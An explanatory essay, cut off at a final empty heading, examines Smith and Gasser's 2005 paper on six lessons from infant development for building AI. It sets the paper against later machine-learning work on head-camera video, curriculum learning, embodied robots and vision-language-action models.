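# Smith and Gasser's "Six Lessons from Babies" and Artificial Intelligence

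## The paper's claim and its audience

In 2005, Linda B. Smith and Michael Gasser of Indiana University published *The Development of Embodied Cognition: Six Lessons from Babies* in the journal *Artificial Life*. In each lesson, they take something psychologists know about how infants learn and recommend it to people who build intelligent machines. They argue more broadly that a child becomes intelligent by growing up in a body, among objects and people, and that an artificial system might have to grow up too.

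Smith is a developmental psychologist. The National Academy of Sciences credits her with co-discovering that infants can learn an object's name from a few examples, and with showing that they first have to learn how to do this. Gasser is a computer scientist who built neural-network models of how people learn language and taught at Indiana until 2012.

The article appeared in a double issue on embodied and situated cognition, where most of the other articles are about robots. Their topics include indoor flying robots, robot controllers that evolve, and a brain-like device that learns to sort what it senses. In *Embodied and Situated Cognition*, their introduction to the issue, Almeida e Costa and Rocha (2005) trace the issue to a seminar they organised in Lisbon in November 2002. According to the programme, *New Robotics, Evolution and Embodied Cognition* (2002), Smith spoke about "The body,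 binding and learning words" on the same day as the roboticists Cynthia Breazeal and Rolf Pfeifer, and Rodney Brooks of MIT gave the last talk of the week. Almeida e Costa and Rocha say their field had taken simple organisms as its models and left abstract human concepts aside, whereas Smith and Gasser were asking these readers to try to build something like a toddler.

### The embodiment hypothesis

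Smith and Gasser define the embodiment hypothesis as the claim that intelligence "emerges in the interaction of an agent with an environment" and results from sensorimotor activity, meaning sensing and moving. An agent is anything that acts, such as an animal, a child or a robot. On this view, a child learns about a cup by reaching for it, dropping it and watching it roll. The child doesn't have to store all of that knowledge as an inner description, because the child can look at the cup again.

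The hypothesis opposes an older view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules. *Developmental robotics* (Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, 2003), a survey of robots modelled on child development, describes the body under this older view as an output device for commands that a program has already worked out from its internal representation of the world. Such a robot turns its camera image into statements (there is a cup on the table, the table is two metres away), reasons from them, and then sends orders to its motors. In principle, a builder could change the robot's body without changing its reasoning.

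Smith and Gasser side with embodiment, but they have a complaint about it as well. Research in that tradition, they write, "has had little to say about symbols, symbolic reasoning, and language". The Lisbon organisers had put the same worry to their speakers, asking whether embodied machines could ever scale up to the symbolic side of human thought. Smith and Gasser's answer is to make language the last of their six lessons:

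1. Be multimodal: learn through several senses at once, so that each can teach the others.
2. Be incremental: start out immature, and let each new ability change what there is to learn next.
3. Be physical: let the body and the world do part of the work of thinking.
4. Explore: move about without a goal, and discover problems as well as solutions.
5. Be social: learn with more capable partners who guide the learning and support it.
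6. Learn a language: acquire a shared system of symbols, and with it more abstract distinctions.

### How intelligence "becomes embodied"

Smith and Gasser set out to explain a quality of human intelligence that they call flexible and inventive. They define neither word, but the lessons suggest they mean coping with situations the learner wasn't prepared for and coming up with new problems as well as new answers, which would exclude great skill at one fixed task.

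Most of the article is about where this quality comes from. A baby's body, experience and partners change together, and each change contributes to the others. An infant who cannot yet reach can only look and listen. Once she reaches, she can feel a toy and hear it rattle while she watches it, and once she crawls, she sees the room move past her. Parents build on whatever she has just begun to do. Her experience therefore changes with age because of what she has already learned. No teacher has to arrange the sequence, which "emerges as a consequence of development itself".

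Smith and Gasser then imagine a machine that has a body with many senses and many ways of acting, along with some pre-programming and hardwiring, and is put straight into a complex world. They hold that it "would fail to meet the standard of even a 3-year-old". They therefore end the article by saying that "intelligence isn't just embodied; it becomes embodied".

The paper's argument depends mostly on the thought experiment, which is also its least supported step. The evidence for it is indirect and comes from animals whose senses develop in an abnormal order and from small neural networks that learn certain tasks only when the easy cases come first. Smith and Gasser also qualify the claim, saying the machine would fall short "unless it were tuned to the detailed statistics of that world". Development does this tuning in a child, but they give no argument that nothing else could do it, and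 long training on recorded data is an obvious candidate.

### What roboticists already had

Smith and Gasser acknowledge that their ideas have precedents. They credit Brooks and his colleagues, and Pfeifer with Christian Scheier, with showing "how solutions may fall out of physical embodiment". Brooks had replaced a robot's central, symbol-using controller with a set of simple modules, each producing one behaviour. The robot's overall behaviour arose from the interaction between the modules and the surroundings. Pfeifer and Scheier put more weight on the body itself. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) summarise the pair's view that shape, friction and the distribution of mass directly affect how an animal or robot moves, so the movement does not come from a central controller alone. Smith and Gasser regard Breazeal's robot Kismet, which traded facial expressions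 and sounds with people, as a first attempt to find out how social interaction gets learning started. They add that exploration was already a key idea in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward.

These acknowledgements may have been a late addition. The manuscript that Smith and Gasser put online lacks the paragraph entirely.

The article mainly adds an interest in development over time to this earlier work. A cleverly designed body gives a robot good solutions on its first day, but Smith and Gasser are interested in how a creature that is bad at nearly everything becomes good at a great many things. Almeida e Costa and Rocha drew the same lesson for the issue's readers, that a body alone is not enough and artificial life should pay more attention to development. They also singled out the treatment of language, since some researchers in the field had thought they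 could do without symbols and representations altogether.

Roboticists were already studying development by 2005, though. Lungarella and colleagues had surveyed the field of developmental robotics, whose members wanted to build better robots and to use them to test theories about children. The survey's table of ten "facets of development" includes incremental growth, self-exploration, spontaneous movement and social interaction, which make up a good part of the six lessons, but it has no entry for language. Four of the ten entries cite a 1994 book that Smith wrote with the psychologist Esther Thelen. So Smith's ideas had reached these roboticists about a decade before the article did, and it mostly gave them a short, ordered statement of the case with language added. In the same issue, Breazeal and colleagues described a robot that develops the ability to imitate faces rather than having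 it from the start. Almeida e Costa and Rocha offered that work as an example of robotics in the spirit of Smith and Gasser.

### Advice or necessity

The article contains two claims, and Smith and Gasser never choose between them. The weaker claim is that the six lessons are useful hints for engineers, and the much stronger one is that flexible and inventive intelligence cannot exist without the kind of development the lessons describe.

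Many of the paper's sentences can be read simply as advice. Smith and Gasser write that developmental psychology "offers usable lessons", that the lessons of human development are "not fully mined", and that closer contact between people who study children and those who build machines would benefit both. When they discuss language, they themselves distinguish what is helpful from what is necessary. They suspect that learners benefit from words whose forms do not overlap in the way that the things they name do. Even if this property does not turn out to be "necessary", they write, it will prove "strongly beneficial".

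Elsewhere Smith and Gasser make bolder claims. They write that starting as a baby is "crucial to the development of the flexible and inventive intelligence that characterizes humankind", and that play is "essential to building inventive forms of intelligence". They come close to a prediction in their preview of the second lesson, where they say that babies' initial immaturity and their particular path from there are "crucial to their eventual outpacing of the world's smartest AI programs".

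That prediction has two parts. The first is that children end up ahead of the best programs, which was plainly true in 2005, but whether it stays true depends on the programs. The second is that children get as far as they do because of the path they take, which could be true however good the programs become.

It is also unclear whether the path is supposed to be crucial only for humans or for machines too. Read literally, the sentence about humankind concerns humans. Perhaps no child becomes inventive without a body, company and play, but a machine could still do so by another route. The fact that people acquire intelligence in a certain way shows that this way works, but not that it is the only one. The necessity reading depends on the thought experiment about the richly endowed body to extend the claim from babies to machines, and the condition about tuning in that experiment allows an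 exception.

The two readings therefore face different tests. A single machine that was flexible and inventive without any childhood would refute the necessity reading. The advice reading would be undermined only if builders who followed the lessons gained nothing. Choosing between the readings has gone from a quibble about wording to the main question about the article, because large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text, became highly capable with no body and no infancy. Smith's later position sounds more like advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Babies Have That Computers Don't?*, a report on her 2018 award address, attributes to her the belief that machine learning could overcome some of its shortcomings by mimicking infants.

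### What AI researchers took from it

The article's definition of the embodiment hypothesis has spread more widely than its lessons. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) used it as the epigraph to their introduction in *Habitat*, which presents a simulator where virtual robots move through 3D scans of real buildings. They wanted to contrast "embodied AI", in which an agent acts in an environment, with "internet AI", in which a program finds patterns in images, videos and text from the web. One of them, Jitendra Malik, has since used the article to argue against language models.

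Habitat's own experiments draw little on how babies develop. The agent is a cylinder 1.5 metres tall and 20 centimetres across, and it can turn left, turn right, move forward 25 centimetres, and stop. The researchers set its task in advance, which is to reach given coordinates in a building without a map. Its body does not change during training; it only gets more practice. With 75 million steps of experience, against five million in an earlier comparison, agents that learned outperformed a classical method that tracks its position while it builds a map. Savva and colleagues had sensible reasons for working in simulation, since training real robots is slow, dangerous and hard to reproduce. But they adopted the idea that intelligence comes from acting without the idea that it comes from growing up.

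A few years later, Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022) defined their field in almost the same wording as the 2005 paper, without citing Smith and Gasser. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* describes the field as the study of "how intelligence emerges from an agent's interactions with its environment". For the field's first generation, it points to robotics, and to Pfeifer in particular.

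Jiang and colleagues make the opposite error. They write that Linda Smith "proposed" the embodiment hypothesis in 2005, and they leave out Gasser. The article introduces the hypothesis as part of a shift that was already under way, and Lungarella and colleagues had traced the idea to Brooks and others in the early 1990s. Smith did contribute to it, but through the 1994 book. Jiang and colleagues also claim that robots with LLMs inside them realise "Smith's vision at computational scale". This is hard to reconcile with the article, because such robots have language before they have a body, whereas the article describes a child's first words as coming after most of a year of looking, touching and moving.

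Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, use the article more narrowly. They cite it once, together with two other works, for the claim that acting on the world lets people learn causes, learn everyday physics, and tie their internal representations to sensation and movement. An LLM can produce the sentence "This avocado is soft", but they argue that it has only a superficial grasp of softness because it has never pressed an avocado. Smith and Gasser's infant studies bear on the human half of this comparison but contain nothing about what a system without a body must lack. Rao and colleagues propose adding networks that choose actions and a world model that predicts the results, without a developmental period like childhood.

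Other writers have widened the hypothesis to cover software. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats the tools an AI agent calls as its "sensorimotor" interface with the world. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) drops the emphasis on bodies, because every agent has one, and instead emphasizes that agent and environment share the computation. An LLM that runs code and reads the output already satisfies a hypothesis this broad, so the two no longer conflict. But the broader hypothesis leaves out the mechanism that Smith and Gasser thought was responsible for learning, in which sight and touch change together as the learner handles an object.

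Smith still speaks to AI researchers, and her emphasis has moved from bodies towards data. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022) reports on a workshop where she argued that infants' bodily development determines what data they can get, and that their behaviour creates, from moment to moment, data for learning. In 2023 she gave an invited talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to AIhub (2024), one of her big questions there was how infants learn from such sparse data, which engineers with no interest in robots can also study.

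## Several senses at once, and experience in order

The first two lessons are about how many senses a baby's data comes through and the order in which it arrives. Smith and Gasser base both on experiments with infants. Machine-learning researchers have since run approximate tests of each, often using video from cameras that infants wore on their heads.

### How sight and touch teach each other

Smith and Gasser begin the first lesson by asking why people have so many senses. Their answer is degeneracy, an idea they take from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, which means that more than one pattern of neural activity can do the same job and that each group of neurons takes part in several jobs. One benefit is that other senses can compensate when one is missing. People learn about space by seeing, hearing, moving and touching, so a blind child can still form spatial concepts comparable to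 a sighted child's. This also limits the lesson's force, because if a child can do without sight, someone building an AI system may fairly ask how few senses would be enough.

The other benefit is that the senses can teach each other. When a baby turns an apple in her hand, its physical properties produce activity in both her visual system and her haptic system, which handles touch. Besides these two mappings from the world to the brain, there are two between the senses, one from visual activity to haptic activity and one back, which Edelman calls reentry. As the apple turns, its shading and texture shift at the same instants as the pressure on her fingers. Because of this time-locked correlation, each sense can act as a teaching signal for the other, with no outside teacher or set task.

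Smith and Gasser find traces of this in adults. In one experiment, people saw a picture and pressed a button if it showed a pitcher. They were faster when the "yes" button was on the same side as the pitcher's handle, although nobody had to reach for anything. Seeing the handle apparently prepared the hand to act. This is consistent with reentry, but it doesn't show that people learned to see pitchers by handling them.

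### Babies and transparent boxes

Transparent objects make a better test because sight and touch give conflicting information about them. The psychologist Adele Diamond put a toy under a box with an opening on one side and let 9-month-olds try to get it. They did better when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, they tried to reach straight through the wall for the toy instead of looking for the opening.

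Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave 8-month-olds either opaque or transparent buckets to play with at home. They told the parents only to put the buckets in the toy box. At 9 months the babies did Diamond's task. Those with opaque buckets failed on the transparent box, as Diamond's babies had, while those with transparent buckets quickly found the opening. Smith and Gasser conclude that by touching what they saw, these babies had learned the subtle visual cues that distinguish a clear wall from empty air.

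This would be strong evidence, since the researchers changed what the babies experienced and then saw a difference in what they could do. But Smith and Gasser cite the study as an unpublished manuscript from 2003, and they don't give the number of babies or the success rates. The general idea has some support in *There or not there* (Marquardt, Cross and colleagues, 2015), a review of research on glass barriers, which concludes that people seem to acquire the ability to see transparency during their first months. The cues to transparency include highlights and distortions of whatever is behind the glass. Researchers still disagreed about how and when infants learn to use them.

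The bucket result could also be explained by better inhibition, the ability to hold back a tempting action, which is what Diamond was studying. A baby might know that the wall is solid and still be unable to stop herself reaching for a toy in plain view. Transparent buckets give practice at holding back because the toy stays visible while the baby goes round the side, and opaque buckets don't. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether the babies learned about transparency or restraint. Animal researchers try to separate the two. For *Unpacking response Inhibition in animals* (2026), they put transparent barriers in chicks' enclosures well before testing, so that the tests would mainly measure restraint.

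A transparent barrier does not always make a toy harder to get. Shinskey and Munakata (2001) found that 7-month-olds who only had to pull down a screen to get a toy did better when the screen was transparent. Much of the difficulty in Diamond's task may come from having to reach around a barrier.

### Learning from pairs of pictures and words

The closest thing to reentry in machine learning is contrastive learning, a form of self-supervised learning in which a network works out which items in its data belong together. The items are usually images and words, not sights and touches. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give a standard version, which they applied to head-camera recordings. One network turns a video frame into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. Another turns the words spoken at about that time into a vector of the same length. For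 a batch of *N* matching pairs, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

$$L_{\text{frame}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j/\tau)}$$

Here **v**ᵢ is the vector for frame *i*, and **u**ᵢ is the vector for the utterance paired with it. Their dot product measures how similar they are. The top of the fraction contains the similarity of the true pair, and the bottom adds up the similarities between that frame and every utterance in the batch. The fraction is in effect the probability that the network assigns to the right utterance. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a penalty, which is zero if that probability is 1 and log *N* if the network gives every utterance the same probability. The temperature, *τ*, controls how much small differences in similarity affect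 the probabilities. At the value Vong and Lake used, 0.07, an utterance whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times the probability.

A second loss works in the other direction, measuring how well the model picks the frame that belongs to each utterance, and the final loss is the average of the two. Training moves the vectors of matching frames and utterances closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart.

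As in the apple example, nobody labels the objects, the model learns from two things occurring together, and each kind of input helps it learn about the other. But the timing is much looser. The model's training pairs each utterance with a frame picked at random from a stretch of about four seconds, whereas the baby feels the apple move at the instant she sees it move. Vong and Lake also freeze most of the image network before this stage, so the words can do little to improve its vision.

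The network also does not act. The baby changes both signals herself by turning the apple, and she can turn it again to check, whereas the network receives pairs that someone else's looking and handling happened to produce.

### A network trained on one child's video

In February 2024, Vong, Wang and colleagues showed in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* how much a network could learn this way. They trained it on 61 hours of video from one child between 6 and 25 months old, about 1% of the child's waking hours, which gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. In the test, the network was given a word and had to choose the matching picture from four. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 common concepts, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers shuffled the training pairs so that frames and utterances no longer belonged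 together, accuracy fell to 26.7%, which indicates that the network had learned from words and images occurring together.

CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, scored 66.7% on frames from the child's own videos, only five points better than the child-trained network. On pictures of 64 kinds of object against a white background, CLIP scored 99.4% and the child-trained network 34.7%. The child-trained network had learned to match many words to objects, but largely as those objects looked in one child's surroundings.

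Vong and colleagues' network mistakenly came to associate the word "hand" with sand, because the people around the child mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand. Smith and Gasser note that infants spend hours watching their own hands turn back and forth. This experience gives a child much more to connect with the word than the occasions on which it was spoken. Vong and colleagues say that children are active, embodied learners, whereas their network had to learn passively.

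The result did not depend on that one child. Vong and Lake trained separate networks on data from three children, using automatic transcripts and 41 concepts. The best network for each child reached 51%, 49% and 43%, with chance at 25%. The weakest result came from a child whose parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. Lake told Scientific American that today's models could generalise meaningfully from less input than they get.

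### What happened with more children and harder tests

A larger test in May 2026 was much less encouraging. In the Meta-led project *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained networks on BabyView, which contains 863 hours of head-camera video. For comparison, they trained the same networks on similar amounts of other material. They tested CLIP+, which combines a contrastive loss with separate training for vision and for text, and LLaVA, which learns by producing captions. The test had over 3,700 trials covering nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction. Chance was 50%, so the scores aren't comparable with Vong's.

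| Training material | Alignment of words and pictures | CLIP+ accuracy | LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant head-camera video | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adult head-camera video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned images | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The alignment score runs from 0 to 1 and uses a CLIP model to measure how different the true pairs are from randomly shuffled ones. A web-trained model may miss some of what happens in an infant's video, but the researchers got the same ranking of captions, instructional video and head-camera video from a second model built for video. Most of what people say around a baby isn't about what the camera sees at that moment.

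Lin and colleagues then deliberately put captions in the good data on the wrong images. CLIP+ scored 65.9% with a quarter of the captions mismatched, 61.2% with three quarters, and 48.8% with all of them. The method tolerates a lot of noise, but infant video is still too noisy for it.

They also tested a claim very close to the first lesson's main one, that the senses educate each other. After training on BabyView's words and pictures together, the text networks did no better on language tests than before. One went from 72.4% to 71.4%, the other from 58.8% to 54.6%. Across the four kinds of material, joint training also did little for vision and often made it worse. This counts against the idea that pairing two streams is enough for each to improve the other, but not against reentry in babies, who have touch and movement and choose what to look at.

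Lin and colleagues suggest several remedies, including following people's gaze and gestures, and tying words to actions and their effects, for which they cite Smith and Gasser. The experiments don't test these remedies. Results with infant video also vary with the test. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a compact model from scratch on infant recordings and gave it ten tasks adapted from a test battery for young children. It beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, on some of them.

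An engineer can more easily solve this problem by using different data. A LLaVA model with large-scale pretraining scored 93.4% on the same test where the baby-trained networks scored near chance. People have already matched the words to the pictures in captioned images, which seems to replace much of what a baby has to do with her own hands and eyes. A machine can learn to connect words with pictures without following the first lesson in full, but the lesson may still be good advice for the harder problem of learning from a baby's sparse data.

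### How reaching and crawling change the input

The second lesson begins by contrasting babies with ordinary machine learning, where an engineer fixes the training set in advance and presents it all at once or in random samples. A baby in effect gets a new training set every few months. By 4 months, an infant who sees two bouncing balls will look at the one that bounces in time with a sound she hears. Once she can reach, she makes similar sounds herself.

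Head cameras have since recorded these changes. A 2016 study by Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith found that infants' views shift from faces towards hands over the first two years. *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, a 2023 study by Sheybani, Hansaria, Smith and colleagues, describes the youngest infants' views as slow to change and visually simple. It also cites an experiment in which a network trained on images from toddlers' cameras classified objects better than one trained on images from adults' cameras in the same setting. Toddlers bring things close to their eyes, so an object fills more of the picture and stands out from the background.

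Smith and Gasser's main example of how such changes affect thinking is the A-not-B error. Jean Piaget discovered it while studying when infants understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. An experimenter hides a toy under a lid at place A, waits three to five seconds, and lets the infant find it. After several rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B in full view of the infant. Infants of 8 to 10 months still reach to A, while those older than 12 months search at B.

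Individual infants stop making the error when they start to move about by themselves. Many other things change at that age, so the timing alone proves little. Researchers found better evidence by putting infants who couldn't yet crawl into baby walkers, which got them moving three to four months early. These infants also began to search correctly earlier than usual. Smith and Gasser think that moving over, into and around things gives an infant new information about where objects are in relation to herself.

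The link between moving around and searching for hidden objects has held up fairly well, although much of the support comes from the people who proposed it. Kermoian and Campos (1988) found that infants who crawled on hands and knees or had used walkers searched better than infants of the same age who had done neither. Campos had also worked on the original walker research. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) still uses the search for hidden objects as one of its two main examples of how moving around helps the mind develop.

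Their other example is fear of heights. Mothers report that newly crawling infants will plunge off a bed but learn to avoid the edge within two to four weeks. The infants could already see depth before this change. When experimenters lower 6-month-olds towards a glass-topped table, the infants put out their arms for a surface just under the glass but not for one four feet down. Falls don't explain the change either, since they are at best weakly related to avoidance. Anderson and colleagues think crawling teaches infants to use the flow of the visual scene to sense their own movement and keep their balance. At a drop, this information partly fails and the infant feels unsteady. If they are right, this is another example of reentry, between vision and balance.

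In the same review, Anderson and colleagues distinguish experience that induces an ability, which would not appear without it, from experience that only speeds the ability up. The walker experiment shows that moving about can make infants search correctly sooner, but not that an infant who never moved would go on reaching to A. The reviewers add that development usually has more than one route to the same ability, and they mention occasional infants who are wary of heights before they can crawl. These points count against the claim that such experience is necessary, even for babies.

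### Does the order matter?

New experience can help a learner even if its order doesn't matter. Smith and Gasser themselves ask whether a builder could start with a baby that listened, looked, reached and walked from the beginning. Their first evidence that this would go badly comes from animals. If researchers open kittens' eyes early, the kittens' sense of smell and its coordination with sight develop abnormally. Disturbing the order in which hearing and vision develop in owls leaves them worse at locating things with either sense. But these animals evolved to develop on a particular schedule, and a machine has no schedule to disrupt unless its designers give it one.

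The rest of the evidence comes from neural networks, above all Jeffrey Elman's 1993 paper on "the importance of starting small". Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in artificial sentences, many of which contained relative clauses, such as "the dogs that the boy feeds bark". The network failed when it got the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when simple sentences came first. It also succeeded on the full range when Elman kept its memory short at first, by wiping it every few words, and then gradually lengthened it. The second method is closer to the lesson, since the data stays the same while the learner matures. Smith and Gasser mention that some critics thought such ordering was cheating.

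A more serious problem, which Smith and Gasser don't mention, is that Douglas Rohde and David Plaut tried to reproduce Elman's advantage in 1999 and couldn't. Their networks learned as well or better when they were given complex sentences from the start. This result became clearer as the artificial language was made more like a real one, with limits on which nouns could go with which verbs. Rohde and Plaut suspected that the original failure came from details of the training, such as very small starting values for the network's connections. So the best-known computer demonstration of this lesson was already in doubt by 2005.

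Sheybani and colleagues tested order on real infant experience. They took head-camera video from three age groups:

- 2 to 4 months: 10 infants, 41 hours
- 6 to 8 months: 10 infants, 42 hours
- 10 to 12 months: 9 infants, 40 hours

The main network learned by filling in hidden parts of video clips. It trained in three stages of 5,000 steps each, and the researchers varied only the order of the videos. They then froze the network and tested how useful its internal representations were for recognising actions in ordinary videos and how toys moved. Youngest-to-oldest order gave the best results, followed by randomly mixed ages and then oldest-to-youngest order. Two other kinds of network also did better with youngest-to-oldest order than with the reverse, but by a smaller margin.

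A network trained only on the youngest infants' video did better than one trained only on the oldest infants', so the reverse order probably did not do badly just because it ended on the simplest video, which was the least like the tests. The researchers traced much of the benefit to the slowness and simplicity of the early views. When they used single frames, or chose frames with similar amounts of visual detail from each age, the gap between the two orders shrank considerably.

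This is better evidence for the lesson than anything in the 2005 article, but it is limited. Each condition had only three runs, and the order mattered less the longer training went on, so an engineer who can train for a long time may gain little from choosing the order.

Results for language have been poorer still. BabyLM is a competition to train language models on 100 million words or fewer, roughly what a child might hear. In its first round, in 2023, many teams tried a curriculum, typically putting easier text before harder text. The organisers reported that these attempts were largely unsuccessful, though a few brought modest improvements. Sorting text by difficulty is only a rough imitation of what Smith and Gasser describe, because a model's progress doesn't change what it reads next the way learning to crawl changes what a baby sees.

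## A physical world and undirected exploration

The next two lessons are about what a baby does and how much her body and surroundings help her. In them, Smith and Gasser make their boldest engineering claim, that a suitable machine could learn just by moving around.

### Knowledge outside the head

Smith and Gasser open the third lesson by saying that some knowledge can be in the body instead of the brain. Their example is the passive walker, a two-legged machine that can walk down a gentle slope without a motor or control program because its legs swing like linked pendulums. Oudeyer, Kachergis and Schueller (2019) explain in *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* that roboticists sometimes call this "morphological computation" because the body does physically what a program would otherwise have to calculate.

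People can rely on their surroundings instead of memorising everything. When rearranging a pattern of squares, for example, they don't memorise it if they can look at it again. In another experiment, adults watched four videos, each in a different place, and later answered questions about them. No video was showing by then, but they still looked at the place where the relevant one had been, so the place itself must have become part of how they remembered the video.

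### Finding the dax

Smith and Gasser's main evidence is that toddlers use places in this way to learn words. They begin with a task devised by the psychologist Dare Baldwin. An experimenter gives a child one unfamiliar toy to play with and then another. Out of the child's sight, she puts each toy in a container, then places the containers on the table. She looks into one and says, "I see a dax in here." Later she takes the toys out and asks for the dax. The child usually picks the right toy, despite never having seen it and heard its name at the same moment.

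Smith and Gasser suggest that the child uses location to link the name to a toy. She played with one toy on her left and the other on her right. If her attention is on the left when she hears the name, she links it to the toy she remembers being there. They prefer this to the more complicated explanation that the child works out what the speaker means.

Smith and Gasser cited their own experiments on this as in preparation and gave no figures. Samuelson, Smith and colleagues published them six years later in *Grounding Word Learning in Space* (2011). They tested children aged 17 to 19 months, using the word "modi". The children chose between two toys, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

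| What the children experienced | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Each toy kept to its own side; experimenter tapped a bucket and named the toy in it | 73% |
| The same, but the toys had swapped sides during play | 48% |
| No buckets; experimenter named the toy while pointing at its empty place | 72% |
| No buckets; experimenter snapped her fingers on one side and said the name | 67% |
| Toys always in the centre, on a red or a blue tray; experimenter named one while pointing at its empty tray | 47% |

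Samuelson and colleagues emphasize the second result because the experimenter's meaning was as clear as before and the children still guessed. But she had filled the buckets out of sight, so a child trying to work out her meaning would also need to know which toy was in which bucket, and the only clue was the side each toy had been on. The empty-table result is better evidence, since pointing at nothing is an odd way to name a toy and it worked just as well. Colour didn't substitute for place, although the children matched the toys to their trays in 70% of later memory checks.

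The most surprising result came when the experimenter pointed at a toy in full view and named it. Children who were new to the toys then chose the correct one 79% of the time. Children who had already played with both toys, and now saw the named one where the other used to be, chose correctly 41% of the time, which was not reliably different from guessing. These groups had only 12 to 16 children each, but the effects are large.

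Places seem to matter in ordinary play too. When 30 parents taught their children the names of two objects, the children learned more if the parent kept each object on its own side (a correlation of 0.69). How often the parent said the names made no detectable difference. Nobody told the parents where to put the objects, so those who kept them on separate sides may have differed in other ways as well.

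### A robot that remembers with its posture

A "place" in these experiments could be a spot on the table or the way the child has to turn to look at that spot. In *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects*, Morse, Benitez and colleagues (2015) built the second possibility into iCub, a humanoid robot. Its controller had three groups of simulated neurons, one for words, one for the look of objects, and one for posture, meaning the joint angles of the eyes, head and torso. The word neurons had no direct connections to the object neurons, so the robot could link a name to an object only through posture.

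When the robot turned left to look at one of two toys, the toy's appearance became linked to that posture. The experimenter then got the robot to turn left again with no toy there and said "modi", which linked the word to the same posture. At the test, both toys were in a new location. Hearing "modi" activated the posture, which activated the appearance of the correct toy, and the robot reached for that toy in 71% of tests over 20 runs. When the robot stood to see the toys and sat to hear the word, or the other way round, the figure was 42%.

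This gave the researchers a prediction that nobody had tested directly on children. They tested it with 16-month-olds on their parents' laps. The children scored 71% when their posture stayed the same and 41% when it changed for the naming.

The close match in the numbers is less impressive than it looks, because Morse and colleagues report results for the learning rate that best fitted the children's data, although the pattern across conditions also held at a much higher rate. A more mundane explanation for the children's results is that moving a toddler in the middle of a task disrupts her memory. In a second task, where the experimenter named a toy in the other toy's old place, toddlers tended to choose the wrong toy. Changing posture made them choose the right one more often, but not reliably above chance. In both tasks, the change moved them towards guessing, which either explanation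 would predict.

For an engineer, the experiments show a resource-efficient way to connect two things that never appear together. Smith and Gasser call it "a trick in a sense". A computer with plenty of memory can store the connection directly, so the experiments are much better evidence for reading the lessons as advice than for reading them as requirements.

### Robots that learn to move last

The leading approach to general-purpose robots in 2026 reverses the baby's order. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a network trained on images and text from the web, and its builders then train it further on recordings of robots moving. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the resulting controller roughly as:

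$$\pi(a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1} \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$$

The model assigns probabilities to sequences of the robot's next *H* movements, given the current camera images *I*, an instruction *ℓ* and the robot's joint positions *q*. The inputs don't usually include touch, and most of these models use only current inputs. They take the advice to look again instead of remembering nearly to its limit, so they should fail the dax task, which depends on remembering where things used to be. Some newer systems add a memory of selected earlier frames.

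When a network learns to move last, attaching the untrained movement module can damage what the network has already learned about the meaning of images and words. Some developers therefore block the module's training signal from reaching the rest of the network, and train that part on a simplified code for movements instead. Handling objects, by contrast, is thought to improve a baby's vision.

Kadam and Parsa also report a test of how different kinds of training data affected π0.5, a model designed to work in unfamiliar homes. Recordings from other robots and other places were important to its success. Web data mixed into the robot training mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. But every version started from a network already trained on web data, so the test didn't measure how a robot would do without that earlier training.

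By late 2026, Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, had tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that the robots had never entered. The chores included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. A Chinese report, 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials, with blind evaluation and no data collected in the homes beforehand.

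A robot that fails at nearly half its chores is not a reliable housekeeper, and Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models (VLAs) with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to a scene. On the other hand, few 3-year-olds could make a bed. Whether Smith and Gasser were right that a machine without a childhood would fall short of a 3-year-old now depends a good deal on which abilities one compares.

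The jump from 9% to 56% came from recordings of people's movements. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure pays people to film themselves doing chores and plans to spend a billion dollars on this within a year.

In a February 2026 talk, *Robot Learning, With Inspiration From Child Development*, Malik proposed a different answer to the shortage of data. He thinks the hardest problem left in robotics is handling objects with many-fingered hands, for which there is far less data than for language and vision. His approach draws on how children acquire motor skills by combining vision, touch and the sense of where their limbs are. The robot would imitate people, using software that reconstructs their bodies, hands and objects in three dimensions from video. It would also practise by trial and error in a physics simulator, because imitation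 alone doesn't teach a controller to account for contact forces. Engineers would still choose what the robot imitates and build the simulated world in which it practises.

### Four babies and a mobile

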